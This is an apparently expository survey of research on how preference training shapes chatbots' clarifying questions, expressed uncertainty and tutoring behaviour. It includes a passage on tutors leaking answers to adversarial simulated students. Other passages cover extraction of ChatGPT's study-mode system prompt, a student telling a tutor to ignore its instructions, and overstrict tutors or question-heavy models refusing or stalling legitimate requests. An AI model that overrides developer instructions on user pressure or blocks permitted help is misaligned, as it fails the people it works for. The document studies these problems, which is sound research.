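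If each person compares the two replies on the spot, the six soccer fans will probably choose the date, since it is what they wanted. The other four may choose the question, in which case the date wins 60% of comparisons. By the formula in the previous section, strong training on that preference (β = 3) would cut such questions from 20% of the model's replies to about 7%.

Suppose the conversation runs for one more exchange. Everyone who got the question names their sport, and the chatbot answers. If it gets the date right for nine of the ten, the question has led to nine correct answers, compared with six for the direct reply. The question is now the better response, even though its wording hasn't changed.

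Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, call these single-turn and double-turn preferences. They suspect that chatbots rarely ask clarifying questions because developers collect single-turn preferences, which can favour a complete but presumptuous answer over a question. Meta's data on thumbs-up ratings fit this suspicion, since users tended to reward the later answer rather than the question that made it possible. Paid raters may be even harsher on questions, because a rater who assumes "football" means soccer will think the answer is correct and see no need to ask.

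### How preference training changed conversational grounding

People in conversation constantly check that they understand each other, a process linguists call grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured how often language models do the same. They counted three grounding acts: clarifying questions about what someone meant, follow-up questions that ask for more information, and messages that only acknowledge what the other person said.

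The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three datasets, covering emotional support, English lessons and charity appeals. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in the human and machine versions. In one lesson, a learner said they were the leader of their class, a bit like a president or mayor. The teacher asked whether they meant a head girl. GPT-3.5 congratulated the learner and remarked on the responsibility.

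On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain a grounding act. The gap varied a great deal. In emotional support conversations, 27.9% of the human messages were follow-up questions, compared with 10.8% of the model's, and the model never asked a clarifying question. In the English lessons, the teachers and the model asked follow-up questions at almost the same rate (12.0% and 11.6%), but the teachers asked for clarification in 3.8% of messages and the model in 0.6%. Part of the gap in acknowledgements may come from style, because Shaikh and colleagues counted only messages that did nothing but acknowledge, and chatbots rarely send those.

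Shaikh and colleagues also measured how often a model and a human used the same act at the same point in a conversation, because frequency alone doesn't show whether a question comes at a sensible moment. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 averaged about 11 for follow-up questions and acknowledgements, and 0.2 for clarifying questions. Two humans averaged about 37.5 on the emotional support conversations, so even people often disagree about when to ask.

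Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at ten points during each stage of training to find out which stage was responsible. Supervised fine-tuning on general chat data had no detectable effect on agreement with the human experts. Agreement fell as DPO went on, with a correlation between training steps and agreement of −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements.

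These correlations measure only how steady the decline was. Between the fine-tuned model and the DPO model, agreement with humans fell from 18.5 to 15.3 for follow-up questions, from 26.9 to 19.3 for acknowledgements and from 12.4 to 9.8 for clarifying questions, with wide margins of error. DPO also started from the fine-tuned version that agreed best with humans, so agreement had more room to fall than to rise. Follow-up questions dropped from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, and clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. The evidence that the model's timing got worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it asked fewer clarifying questions.

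The preference data are a likely reason for the loss of follow-up questions. In the dataset, UltraFeedback, 13.77% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of dispreferred ones. Like Meta's count of follow-up questions, these figures include generic closing offers, and the preferred replies may have been chosen for other reasons. AI systems generated most of UltraFeedback, so it is weak evidence of what people dislike.

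In a second test, Shaikh and colleagues examined Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on real human feedback. The rate of grounding acts fell by an average of 12.1% after DPO and 7.0% after PPO, a common algorithm for full reinforcement learning. Agreement with the human experts fell by about 40% under both. Training on human preferences thus had a similar effect in these models, though they are all small and old by 2026 standards.

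### Marking down expressed doubt

A chatbot can also leave ambiguity open by saying that it isn't sure. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models from 2023 multiple-choice questions under dozens of different instructions. The models seldom expressed doubt unless told to indicate how certain they were. Even counting the answers to those instructions, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for those that expressed doubt.

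Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer. People relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when it began with something like "I'm certain it's" or with a plain opening such as "The answer is", but only about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. A model can therefore mislead people by not expressing doubt, even if it never claims to be certain.

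Zhou and colleagues found that the human annotators of preference-training datasets were biased against text that expressed uncertainty, and they identify RLHF as a key contributor to overconfidence. Some of that bias may be reasonable, because a hedged answer is less useful when the plain one is correct. A reward should penalise expressions of doubt only when the model had no reason to doubt.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added confidence scores to pairs of identical replies, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. Reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, whether the reply was good or bad. This isolates stated confidence better than a comparison of ordinary replies could. However, few real replies end with a score out of ten, and the test did not measure how people would have rated the same pairs.

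One of the two repairs that Leng and colleagues propose retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The other changes the reward during training:

r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the reward for the reply without its confidence statement, "average" is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating high confidence increases the reward only when r̂ is above the average. For example, if the average is 0.6, a reply with r̂ = 1.0 gets 1.32 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.68 if it states 10%. A reply with r̂ = 0.2 gets −0.12 at 90% confidence and 0.52 at 10%.

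Both methods made stated confidence match accuracy more closely. On a set of school mathematics problems, retraining the reward model for Llama 3 8B reduced the average mismatch by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. But neither method checks whether answers are correct, so if the reward model scores a persuasive mistake highly, the language model still learns to state it confidently.

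More recent work suggests that models' failure to hold back is partly a default that instructions can change. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. By default, the models answered correctly or declined appropriately in 32% to 43% of cases. A one-line instruction to abstain when necessary raised this to between 58% and 66%. The researchers could also usually tell from a model's internal activity whether a question lacked the information needed to answer it, yet the models often answered such questions anyway. The study did not compare versions before and after preference training, so it cannot show where the habit came from.

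### Labelling a question by the answer it leads to

Double-turn labelling turns the football example into a training method. For each request, Zhang and colleagues collect the answers that k different users were looking for. They simulate each user's reply to the clarifying question, let the model answer, and score the question by

score = (number of users who get the answer they wanted) / k

A direct answer is scored the same way, by the share of users for whom it is right. DPO then uses the reply with the higher score as the preferred one, or the direct answer if the scores are tied.

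If all ten people meant soccer, the question and the date would both score 1, and the tie rule would teach the model to answer. In the original example, the direct answer would also win if the chatbot asked "Could you tell me more?", because people would mostly repeat themselves, the chatbot would guess soccer again, and the score would stay at 0.6. It would win too if the chatbot asked a good question but then got half the dates wrong.

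Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,960 factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and combine the share of wanted answers a system found with the share of its answers that were right.

| Model's behaviour and training | Average turns | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
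| Always asks, supervised fine-tuning only | 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO with a single-turn reward model | 2 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with double-turn labels | 2 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, supervised fine-tuning only | 1.12–1.43 | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses, DPO with double-turn labels | 1.56–1.61 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn labels clearly produced better questions than the single-turn reward model did. But that comparison only covers models that always ask, so it shows that single-turn scores are a poor guide to which questions are useful. It doesn't directly test whether those scores favour answering over asking.

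Teaching a model to choose between asking and answering was harder. The Llama 2 version matched the human labels of which requests were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% expected from choosing at random at the same rate. It was better at recognising when its direct answer would be right.

Asking also helped on unambiguous requests, where Llama 3's score rose from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that questions help models recover correct answers in general. The gain may also have come from the simulated user, which had access to the right answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it word for word, but the remaining replies could still include hints that a real person who doesn't know the answer couldn't give.

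### Rewarding questions directly

Two projects from 2026 use reinforcement learning to reward questions as the conversation unfolds. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, introduce AskBench, a test built by removing details from ordinary exam questions. One original question described a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain. The altered version mentioned only a patient with chest pain. A checklist records what is missing, and an AI judge plays the user, revealing a detail only if the model asks for it. The training uses similar checklists and these rewards:

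| Stage | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last turn | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| | Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| | Asks about some of the missing details | +0.8 |
| | Asks about all of them | +1.0 |
| Last turn | Answers correctly | +1.0 |
| | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| | Is still asking | −2.0 |

Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way raised its accuracy on questions with missing details from 33.2% to 61.5%. It obtained every missing detail before answering 67.9% of the time, up from 21.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, had 56.7% accuracy but obtained all the details only 12.4% of the time, so it must often have guessed correctly.

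The trained model also asked questions when it didn't need to. On separate, clearly specified tasks, it answered directly 62.5% of the time, down from 100% before training. The reported rates are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been only eight of these tasks. But the drop makes sense, because a reward that always penalises an immediate answer doesn't teach the model when one is appropriate. The same AI judge supplied the rewards and scored the final test, which may have inflated the trained model's results.

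Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, separate the decision to ask from the quality of the question. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer. The first measures how much the user's reply helped:

information gain = ln P(right answer, with the user's reply) − ln P(right answer, without it)

A frozen copy of the model supplies both probabilities. Suppose a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. If the user's reply to "Which period are you asking about?" raises the probability of the right figure from 20% to 80%, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, giving a reward of 0.42. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user just repeats the request, the gain is close to zero. (These probabilities are invented, but Li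 and colleagues report an example with the same two questions, in which only the specific one led to the right figure.)

The second reward adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request. It subtracts 0.3 when the model fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. It adds nothing when the model answers a clear request directly.

CIGAsk raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, from 0.581 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.795 out of 1. The model asked a clarifying question on 87.3% of ambiguous requests, compared with only 17.1% without the ambiguity reward. Without the information gain, it still asked on 76.3%, but the score for its answers after a question fell from 0.768 to 0.700.

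The model also asked for clarification on 26.0% of clear requests. Most requests are clear, and only 16% of those in PACIFIC are ambiguous. At these rates, about three in five of the model's questions would go to people who had already said what they meant. On two sets of general trivia, the model asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten requests.

Neither reward would help the algebra student much. Under both, a question counts as useful only if it helps the model reach a known answer, and the model can find x = 17 without the student's help. CIGAsk would give "What have you tried so far?" almost no credit for information gain and would subtract 0.3 for asking about a clear request. Zhao and colleagues' reward would subtract 0.8 because the question doesn't ask for a missing detail. Training like this could make a chatbot better at clarifying a student's request but discourage it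 from checking how much the student understands.

### Where models stand

Some released models ask too few clarifying questions, and others ask too many. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 short conversations that begin with an ambiguous request. The simulated user then replies in one of six ways. The model should answer after a precise reply or a refusal to explain further, and should usually ask again if the reply is vague, irrelevant, contradictory or false. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for six of the models.

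| Model | All users | Precise user | Vague user | User who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.1 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 39.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.8 | 36.8 | 94.8 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.4 | 48.7 | 95.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 81.9 | 40.7 |
| o3 | 64.2 | 55.9 | 73.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 96.6 | 36.5 | 72.9 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models consistently ask too little, especially as conversations get longer. GPT-4.1 made the right decision 77.7% of the time on the first turn and 55.9% on the third, and o3 fell from 71.8% to 41.4%. But some models also asked too much. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always kept asking after the user had refused to say more, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually asked again when the user had just given a precise reply. The small Qwen model answered almost regardless of what the user said. If preference training pushes models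 towards answering at once, other parts of training have evidently outweighed that push in some models.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, include the cost of asking in the score. Their benchmark, RegretBench, gives each conversation

reward = 1 if the model identifies what the user meant, otherwise 0, minus the cost of the model's words, minus penalties for unhelpful questions

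The model's regret is the difference between its reward and that of a planning program with access to the possible meanings and the questions that would distinguish them. The table scales regret so that 0 means the model matches the planning program and 1 means it does no better than answering immediately.

| Model | Meaning identified | Average turns spent asking | Reward | Scaled regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
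| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 71.7% | 1.45 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout identified the user's meaning as often as GPT-4.1, but needed so many more words and questions that it hardly improved on answering at once. K2-Think V2 did far worse. Most of its loss came from the penalty for length, about 4.58 points, and only 0.48 from penalties for unhelpful questions. Its score therefore depends heavily on the per-word penalty Ta and colleagues chose, and a user who doesn't mind a long conversation would rank the models differently. Neither benchmark covers the leading models of late 2026.

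### When asking doesn't help

The simplest fix is to tell a model to ask more questions. When Shaikh and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of its messages, about 1.5 times the human supporters' rate. Agreement with the humans on when to ask these questions also rose, from 12.5 to 26.4. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.2% of messages, but their timing matched the humans' slightly less well than chance.

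Shaikh and colleagues point out that a chatbot that always checks its understanding would be irritating, though they did not measure this. The simulated users in the other experiments can't get irritated. They answer every question a model asks unless the researchers tell them not to, whereas a real person might close the tab. Rewarding a model for asking questions without accounting for irritation could train it to ask far more than people will put up with.

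Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model when to ask, provided the examples show it, although even a justified question is wasted if the model then gives a wrong answer. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) fine-tuned two small models on PACIFIC's conversations, which include good clarifying questions. Before training, the models almost never asked about ambiguous requests. Afterwards they asked for clarification on 68% and 71% of them, and still answered nearly all the clear ones directly. Shaikh and colleagues may have found no effect because their general chat data contained few questions.

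But when the models did ask about an ambiguous request, their final answers were correct only 28% and 18% of the time. Su and Healey attribute this mainly to the models failing to use the user's reply. Some of the questions were also about the wrong thing, and the simulated user replied only that they were irrelevant. On the same benchmark, CIGAsk gave much better answers after asking, which suggests that rewarding useful questions can help with both problems. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Li and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers and included questions about clear requests.

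Kamiński and colleagues tested how much the timing of a model's questions matters. They had four models ask questions at different moments in 423 scripted conversations, in which a user reveals the requirements of a task one message at a time. Asking at random moments reduced success in every model, in one case from 76% to 51%. When a detector chose the moments based on the model's internal activity, two models did better than when they were not prompted to ask, one did about the same and one did worse. The model that did worse, Qwen 3.5 9B, succeeded 72% of the time even when its questions were timed with perfect knowledge of when information was missing, against 76% with no intervention. Restating everything the user had said, before the model gave its final answer, raised success in all four models.

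Asking helped so little partly because the scripted users supplied most of the missing requirements even when the model didn't ask, and the models usually corrected their early answers once they had those details. A chatbot can't make that correction when someone sends one unclear message and leaves with the first answer.

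## Why chatbots give away answers when asked to tutor

A tutoring chatbot usually has the answer already and is supposed to withhold it while the student works, but many give it away once the student presses for it. This differs from asking what a user means, which a chatbot does while it is still looking for the right answer.

### How the answer comes out

Suppose a school has instructed a chatbot to give only hints, and an algebra student pastes in 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. The chatbot suggests expanding the bracket. The student doesn't get it, so the chatbot shows that the left side becomes 3x − 12, which is a good part of the work. The student says they have been at this for an hour and just want the answer. The chatbot apologises, moves the x terms to one side "so we can see it together" and arrives at x = 17. Each reply gives a little more than the last, and none looks unreasonable on its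 own.

Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, trace a real chat between a university student and a chatbot instructed to guide students. The chatbot kept guiding until the student explicitly demanded the answer, then revealed it. Some designers intend this. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes a tutor for mathematical proofs that is instructed not to give direct answers but still gives one to a student who keeps asking, because the designers did not want to prohibit answers outright.

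A tutor can also do the student's work without stating the answer. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two university programming courses. Before each reply, ordinary program code limits how much help the language model may give, on an eight-step scale from encouragement to the full solution. When scripted students demanded code, the tutor at first produced fragments and templates with blanks. After Pisan blocked those, it sometimes named the exact bug in words, such as a "less than or equal" that should have been "less than". The equivalent in algebra would be "you forgot to multiply the 4 by 3", which leaves the student almost nothing to find.

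### How often tutors give in

Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, gave LLM tutors the answers to 240 school mathematics problems, with instructions never to reveal them. A second model played the student. One version of this model only had instructions to press for the answer, while the researchers had also trained another on simulated conversations full of such attempts. The table shows how often the tutor gave the answer away.

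| Tutor | Instructed student | Trained student | Trained student, tutor reasons before replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 34% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4% | 70% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | – | 80% | 8% |
| TutorRL-7B | 17% | 83% | – |
| SocraticLM | 34% | 70% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | 4.6% | – |

The first column makes the tutors look better than they were, because the instructed student often dropped its role and solved the problem itself. This happened in 61% to 75% of conversations with the three smaller general-purpose models. The trained student rarely did this, but it is a stress test, and few real students would argue so persistently.

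Larger models were not always better at withholding answers, since Qwen2.5 72B leaked more than the 32B version. TutorRL-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained to teach, gave away answers as often as the original, though after more turns (8.7 on average, against 6.3). Making the tutor reason about its guidance before each reply helped much more.

GPT-5, a 2025 model, rarely gave the answer away, although it once told the student that the answer lay between 9 and 11, which Zhao and colleagues did not count as a leak. They also cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT disclosed solutions in 66% of tutoring interactions. The two tests are too different for their results to measure progress, but GPT-5 clearly could follow an instruction to withhold the answer.

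Hints can also add up to a solution. When the test used programming tasks, the trained student got a complete working program out of Qwen2.5 7B in 88% of conversations. The tutor often began with guiding questions, moved on to an outline and then pieces of code, and finally combined them.

Stricter limits can also block legitimate help. In the first test of Pisan's tutor, about 77% of replies to students who were pressing for answers gave no more help than allowed. But an automated judge also sent back 43% of replies to students who were honestly asking for help, partly because the limit was too low for someone trying to fix a bug. After several rounds of repairs, the first figure rose to 100% and the second fell to 0%. Each test had only about two dozen scripted turns, and Pisan used the failures to guide the repairs, so real students will probably expose new weaknesses.

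Chatbots don't always tutor worse in longer conversations. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which tests how well models support students with challenging behaviour, reports success rates of 45.8% in four-turn conversations and 46.8% in eight-turn ones. However, it measures the overall quality of support, and a tutor can fail at that without revealing any answers.

### Four possible causes

*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) attributes chatbots' habit of giving away answers to RLHF, which it says rewards helpfulness one turn at a time and so penalises withholding answers. The evidence on thumbs-up ratings and clarifying questions makes this plausible, but three other parts of training could produce the same behaviour.

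Pretraining is one reason chatbots give away answers when asked to tutor. The web is full of answer keys, worked solutions and forum threads that answer questions directly. Written conversations in which an expert patiently withholds an answer are probably much rarer. In supervised fine-tuning, most example replies to mathematics questions presumably solve them too. Rewards for correct final answers also favour solutions over hints. Human preferences for direct answers would add to these three influences.

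Comparing a model before and after each training stage could separate these causes. If pretraining were responsible, the model would favour solutions before any further training, whereas an effect of preferences would show up as fewer hints from the preference-trained version than from the fine-tuned one. Shaikh and colleagues made this comparison for clarifying and follow-up questions, but there is less evidence on hints.

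The closest measurement is in *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models* by Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024). They took simulated biology lessons in which a student had made a mistake, and measured three small models' perplexity on a hint and on the solution. Perplexity is lower for text to which a model assigns a higher probability. The researchers then trained the models on tutoring conversations, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO.

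| Model | Hint, before | Solution, before | Hint, after | Solution, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.02 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.11 | 2.06 | 1.86 | 5.49 |
| Zephyr 7B | 2.05 | 2.09 | 1.91 | 16.44 |

Sonkar and colleagues write that the "base" models were more inclined to give solutions than hints. These were released chat models that had already been through instruction tuning, and the "before" columns show almost no leaning either way. The figures therefore can't show whether a preference for solutions began in pretraining, which would be good evidence against blaming RLHF alone. They also don't show that later training had created a strong preference. A model might also assign a high probability to a ready-made hint and still give the solution when it generates its own reply.

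Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, but DPO improved the models' tutoring decisions further. Sonkar and colleagues checked how often the models agreed with a GPT-4 tutor on whether the student was right, what to do next and whether to move on. For Llama, agreement rose from 64% after fine-tuning to 77% after DPO. The fine-tuned version's agreement also fell during conversations, from 75% to 60% by the eighth round, while the preference-trained versions stayed near 75%.

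Preference training can therefore make a model a steadier tutor when the preferred replies are good tutoring. In this case, GPT-4 wrote the preferred replies by following a teaching script. Thumbs-up ratings from students might have produced quite different preference pairs.

### Looking for the cause inside a model

In a 2026 experiment, a researcher searched the internal activity of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for the reason chatbots give away answers. As this model reads text, each layer produces a list of 2,304 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Using conversations between human teachers and simulated students, the researcher compared the model's activity for replies that made the student think with its activity for replies that told them the answer. The average difference gave a direction in that space, which the researcher called the Teacher Axis. A second direction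 captured how instruction tuning had shifted the model's activity on neutral prompts.

The cosine similarity between the shift caused by training and the Teacher Axis was +0.029, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. Almost none of the shift was therefore along the axis. The experimenter concluded that training pulls models away from tutoring, but that should have produced a clearly negative number.

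Chance would also produce a similarity near zero, since two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.02. The method may miss real changes, because the experiment found a similarity of only +0.041 between the tuning shift and a direction for assistant-like behaviour, which tuning presumably strengthened. The experiment also compared the model before and after all instruction tuning, so it cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of RLHF.

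The experimenter also gave the tuned model conversations in which the student said things like "I'm confused". Near the final layer, the model's activity moved away from the tutoring end of the axis by a small but statistically significant amount. This could be a sign of giving in to the student. However, human teachers wrote the replies in these conversations, so the model's own replies were not tested. Explaining more to a confused student is also often good teaching.

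The experimenter tried to change the untuned model's behaviour by pushing its activity along the Teacher Axis, but this failed. In a small pilot, the share of replies that made the student think rose from 15% to 20%. With 200 prompts it stayed at 6%, and a push in a random direction gave 7.5%. The experimenter did not try this on the tuned version, which people would use as a tutor.

All of this is consistent with human preferences being a cause, but also with other causes. It is easier to show that models can tutor better than they do by default.

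### Choosing when to help

A tutor that never reveals an answer has a perfect leakage score but can still teach badly. It might ask a lost student a fifth leading question when they need to see an example. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues built a benchmark, TutorMoments, to test whether models choose the right kind of help.

Twenty-seven experienced educators read transcripts of online mathematics tutoring with American children. They marked moments when the tutor should have made the task more accessible, and moments when the student was ready for a harder challenge, such as explaining why an answer was right. At 520 of these moments, half of each kind, a model replaced the human tutor for three replies to a simulated student.

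The plain prompt only instructed the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The guided prompt explained when to support a student and when to demand more. The table shows how often tutors responded appropriately. Doing more of the thinking than the student needed counted as a failure in either situation.

| Tutor | Support, plain prompt | Challenge, plain prompt | Support, guided prompt | Challenge, guided prompt |
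|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 20.8% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 22.3% | 89.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.5% | 8.8% | 71.2% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9% | 4.6% | 77.3% | 53.1% |

The human tutors scored 45.8% for support and 18.2% for challenge. These scores are not a fair standard for good tutoring, because the educators had looked partly for moments the tutors handled badly.

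With the plain prompt, all the models helped too much and seldom challenged a student who was ready. They did much better with the guided prompt, so they had the ability but did not use it by default. Some of the gain may come from the prompt describing what the benchmark rewards. The automated scoring recognised only 55% of the challenges that educators identified in the human sessions, so the true rates of challenge may be higher.

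Models that challenged students more did not always show better judgement. With the guided prompt, most models asked students to justify their answers about three to five times as often as the human tutors did. Claude Opus 4.8's scores rose sharply, but it varied its mix of moves between the two kinds of moment barely more than before. A model can score well by routinely combining some help with a request for an explanation, without working out which one the student needs.

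The educators often disagreed as well. When several of them judged the same moment, they all agreed on whether it called for support 68% of the time, and on whether it called for challenge 63% of the time. This makes it hard to write a rule for when a hint is right, and even harder to reward a model for following one.

### Students who ignore the hints

Even a well-timed hint doesn't help a student who ignores it. Neagu and colleagues used an AI judge to rate how far students followed the tutor in 9,490 chats, from −1 (the student leads) to +1 (the student follows).

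| Setting | Average student uptake |
|---|---|
| Four benchmark datasets | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Khan Academy tutor, selected chats | 0.68 |
| English writing tutor, university students | 0.36 |
| Science and engineering tutor, university students | 0.30 |
| Two chatbots with no tutoring instructions | −0.02 and −0.07 |

Three of the four benchmark datasets include at least some simulated students. The fourth pairs real students with human tutors and has a score of 0.76, so the human tutor may make a difference. Neagu and colleagues point out that a student can ignore a chatbot's question without seeming rude or incapable.

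Chatbots that gave more guidance got slightly more uptake, but the link was weak. Neagu and colleagues don't regard low uptake as a failure in itself. A student who skips "What do you think comes first?" to ask about the exact step they are stuck on may be managing their own learning well. Another student who skips it may just want something to copy. The scores measure who is steering the conversation, not whether the student learned anything.

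A developer who tests a tutor only with cooperative students will therefore overestimate how well it works. A tutor can also be too strict. Pisan treats blocking honest requests as a serious failure because frustrated students can go back to an ordinary chatbot, where they get no hints.

### Learning modes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The main commercial products offer tutoring modes in the same app as the ordinary chatbot. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks questions, gives hints and checks understanding. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode*, it runs on custom system instructions rather than a model trained separately to tutor. OpenAI chose this approach to learn quickly from student feedback, and accepted that the mode would behave inconsistently and make mistakes. Willison (2025), in the blog post *OpenAI*, reports getting the chatbot to output what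 appear to be these instructions, with the same text each time.

OpenAI planned to train the tutoring behaviour into its main models after learning what worked through "iteration and student feedback". If that feedback consists of ratings, training on it could remove the hints again.

The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT* notes that students can turn study mode off at any time. They then return to the standard version, which the team behind ChatGPT admits students can use as an "answer machine", according to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026).

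Evidence on whether study mode improves learning is limited. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* reports early findings from a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for neuroscience and microeconomics exams. Some used one of two versions of study mode, while the control group used ordinary online resources without AI. Study-mode students scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, according to TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*, but Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* notes no such gain in neuroscience. As described, the study had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the hints helped or whether any chatbot explanation would have worked as well.

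OpenAI argues that single exams miss how AI changes learning over time. In March 2026 it released tools for tracking AI's effects on persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reported that no long-term studies had yet shown how generative AI affects learning. The Durham article raises concerns about a company inventing a new measure for its own product. That is fair, but an exam taken after a few study sessions can't show whether students become dependent on a chatbot over a year.

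Claude's Learning Mode and Gemini's Guided Learning also rely on instructions, according to *TeachLM* (2025), though Guided Learning incorporates LearnLM, Google's work on adapting Gemini for teaching. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes Guided Learning as explaining concepts gradually and checking understanding with short prompts. The TeachLM researchers tried all three companies' modes dozens of times and found that they gave away answers, relied on multiple-choice questions and often missed what the student needed. The tests were informal and used 2025 models, and the researchers were developing a rival approach based on further training.

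*The Assistance Dilemma* cites evidence that fine-tuning on conversations between teachers and students can make a model lose core mathematical reasoning. A general chatbot must also serve people who only want to check a result, and tutoring instructions are easy to switch off for them.

### What developers' policies say about reliance

Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in how to write it. The case is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that their reliance is not in their interest.

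The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's 2024 description of how its models should behave, includes an example about tutoring. A developer has set up the model as a mathematics tutor that gives hints but not full solutions, and a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep working through the problem with the student, because the developer's instructions take priority over the user's. This rule lets a school's own app keep to hints, but it does little for students using ChatGPT directly, who can leave study mode whenever they like.

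In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec that discourages emotional reliance on the assistant. The section addresses the risk that people become isolated from others, which is a different problem from students losing the ability to solve equations alone.

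## Rewards that count what the user gains later

A developer can change the reward instead of relying on tutoring instructions, which students can switch off. Several research groups have delayed the judgement of a reply until the user has made a decision, finished a document or tried to solve a problem.

Real results can take days or weeks to arrive, so most of this work simulates the user with a second language model. The developer scores the chatbot by what that model does next. The table lists measures of later results alongside two measures of the teaching itself.

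| What the reward counts | When | Who or what judges | How a model could score well without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with a decision | After the outcome is known | The user, or a model playing the user | Recommend things whose faults appear later still |
| Success at a task | A few messages after the reply | A reference solution and an AI judge | Do the task for the user |
| Solving the problem just discussed | At the end of the conversation | An answer key | State the answer |
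| Solving a new problem alone | After the conversation | An answer key | Drill one type of problem |
| The style of the reply | At once | An AI judge | Ask questions that only sound deep |
| The quality of the teaching | On reading the conversation | A teacher | Suit teachers' tastes and exhaust the student |

### Rating advice after seeing the result

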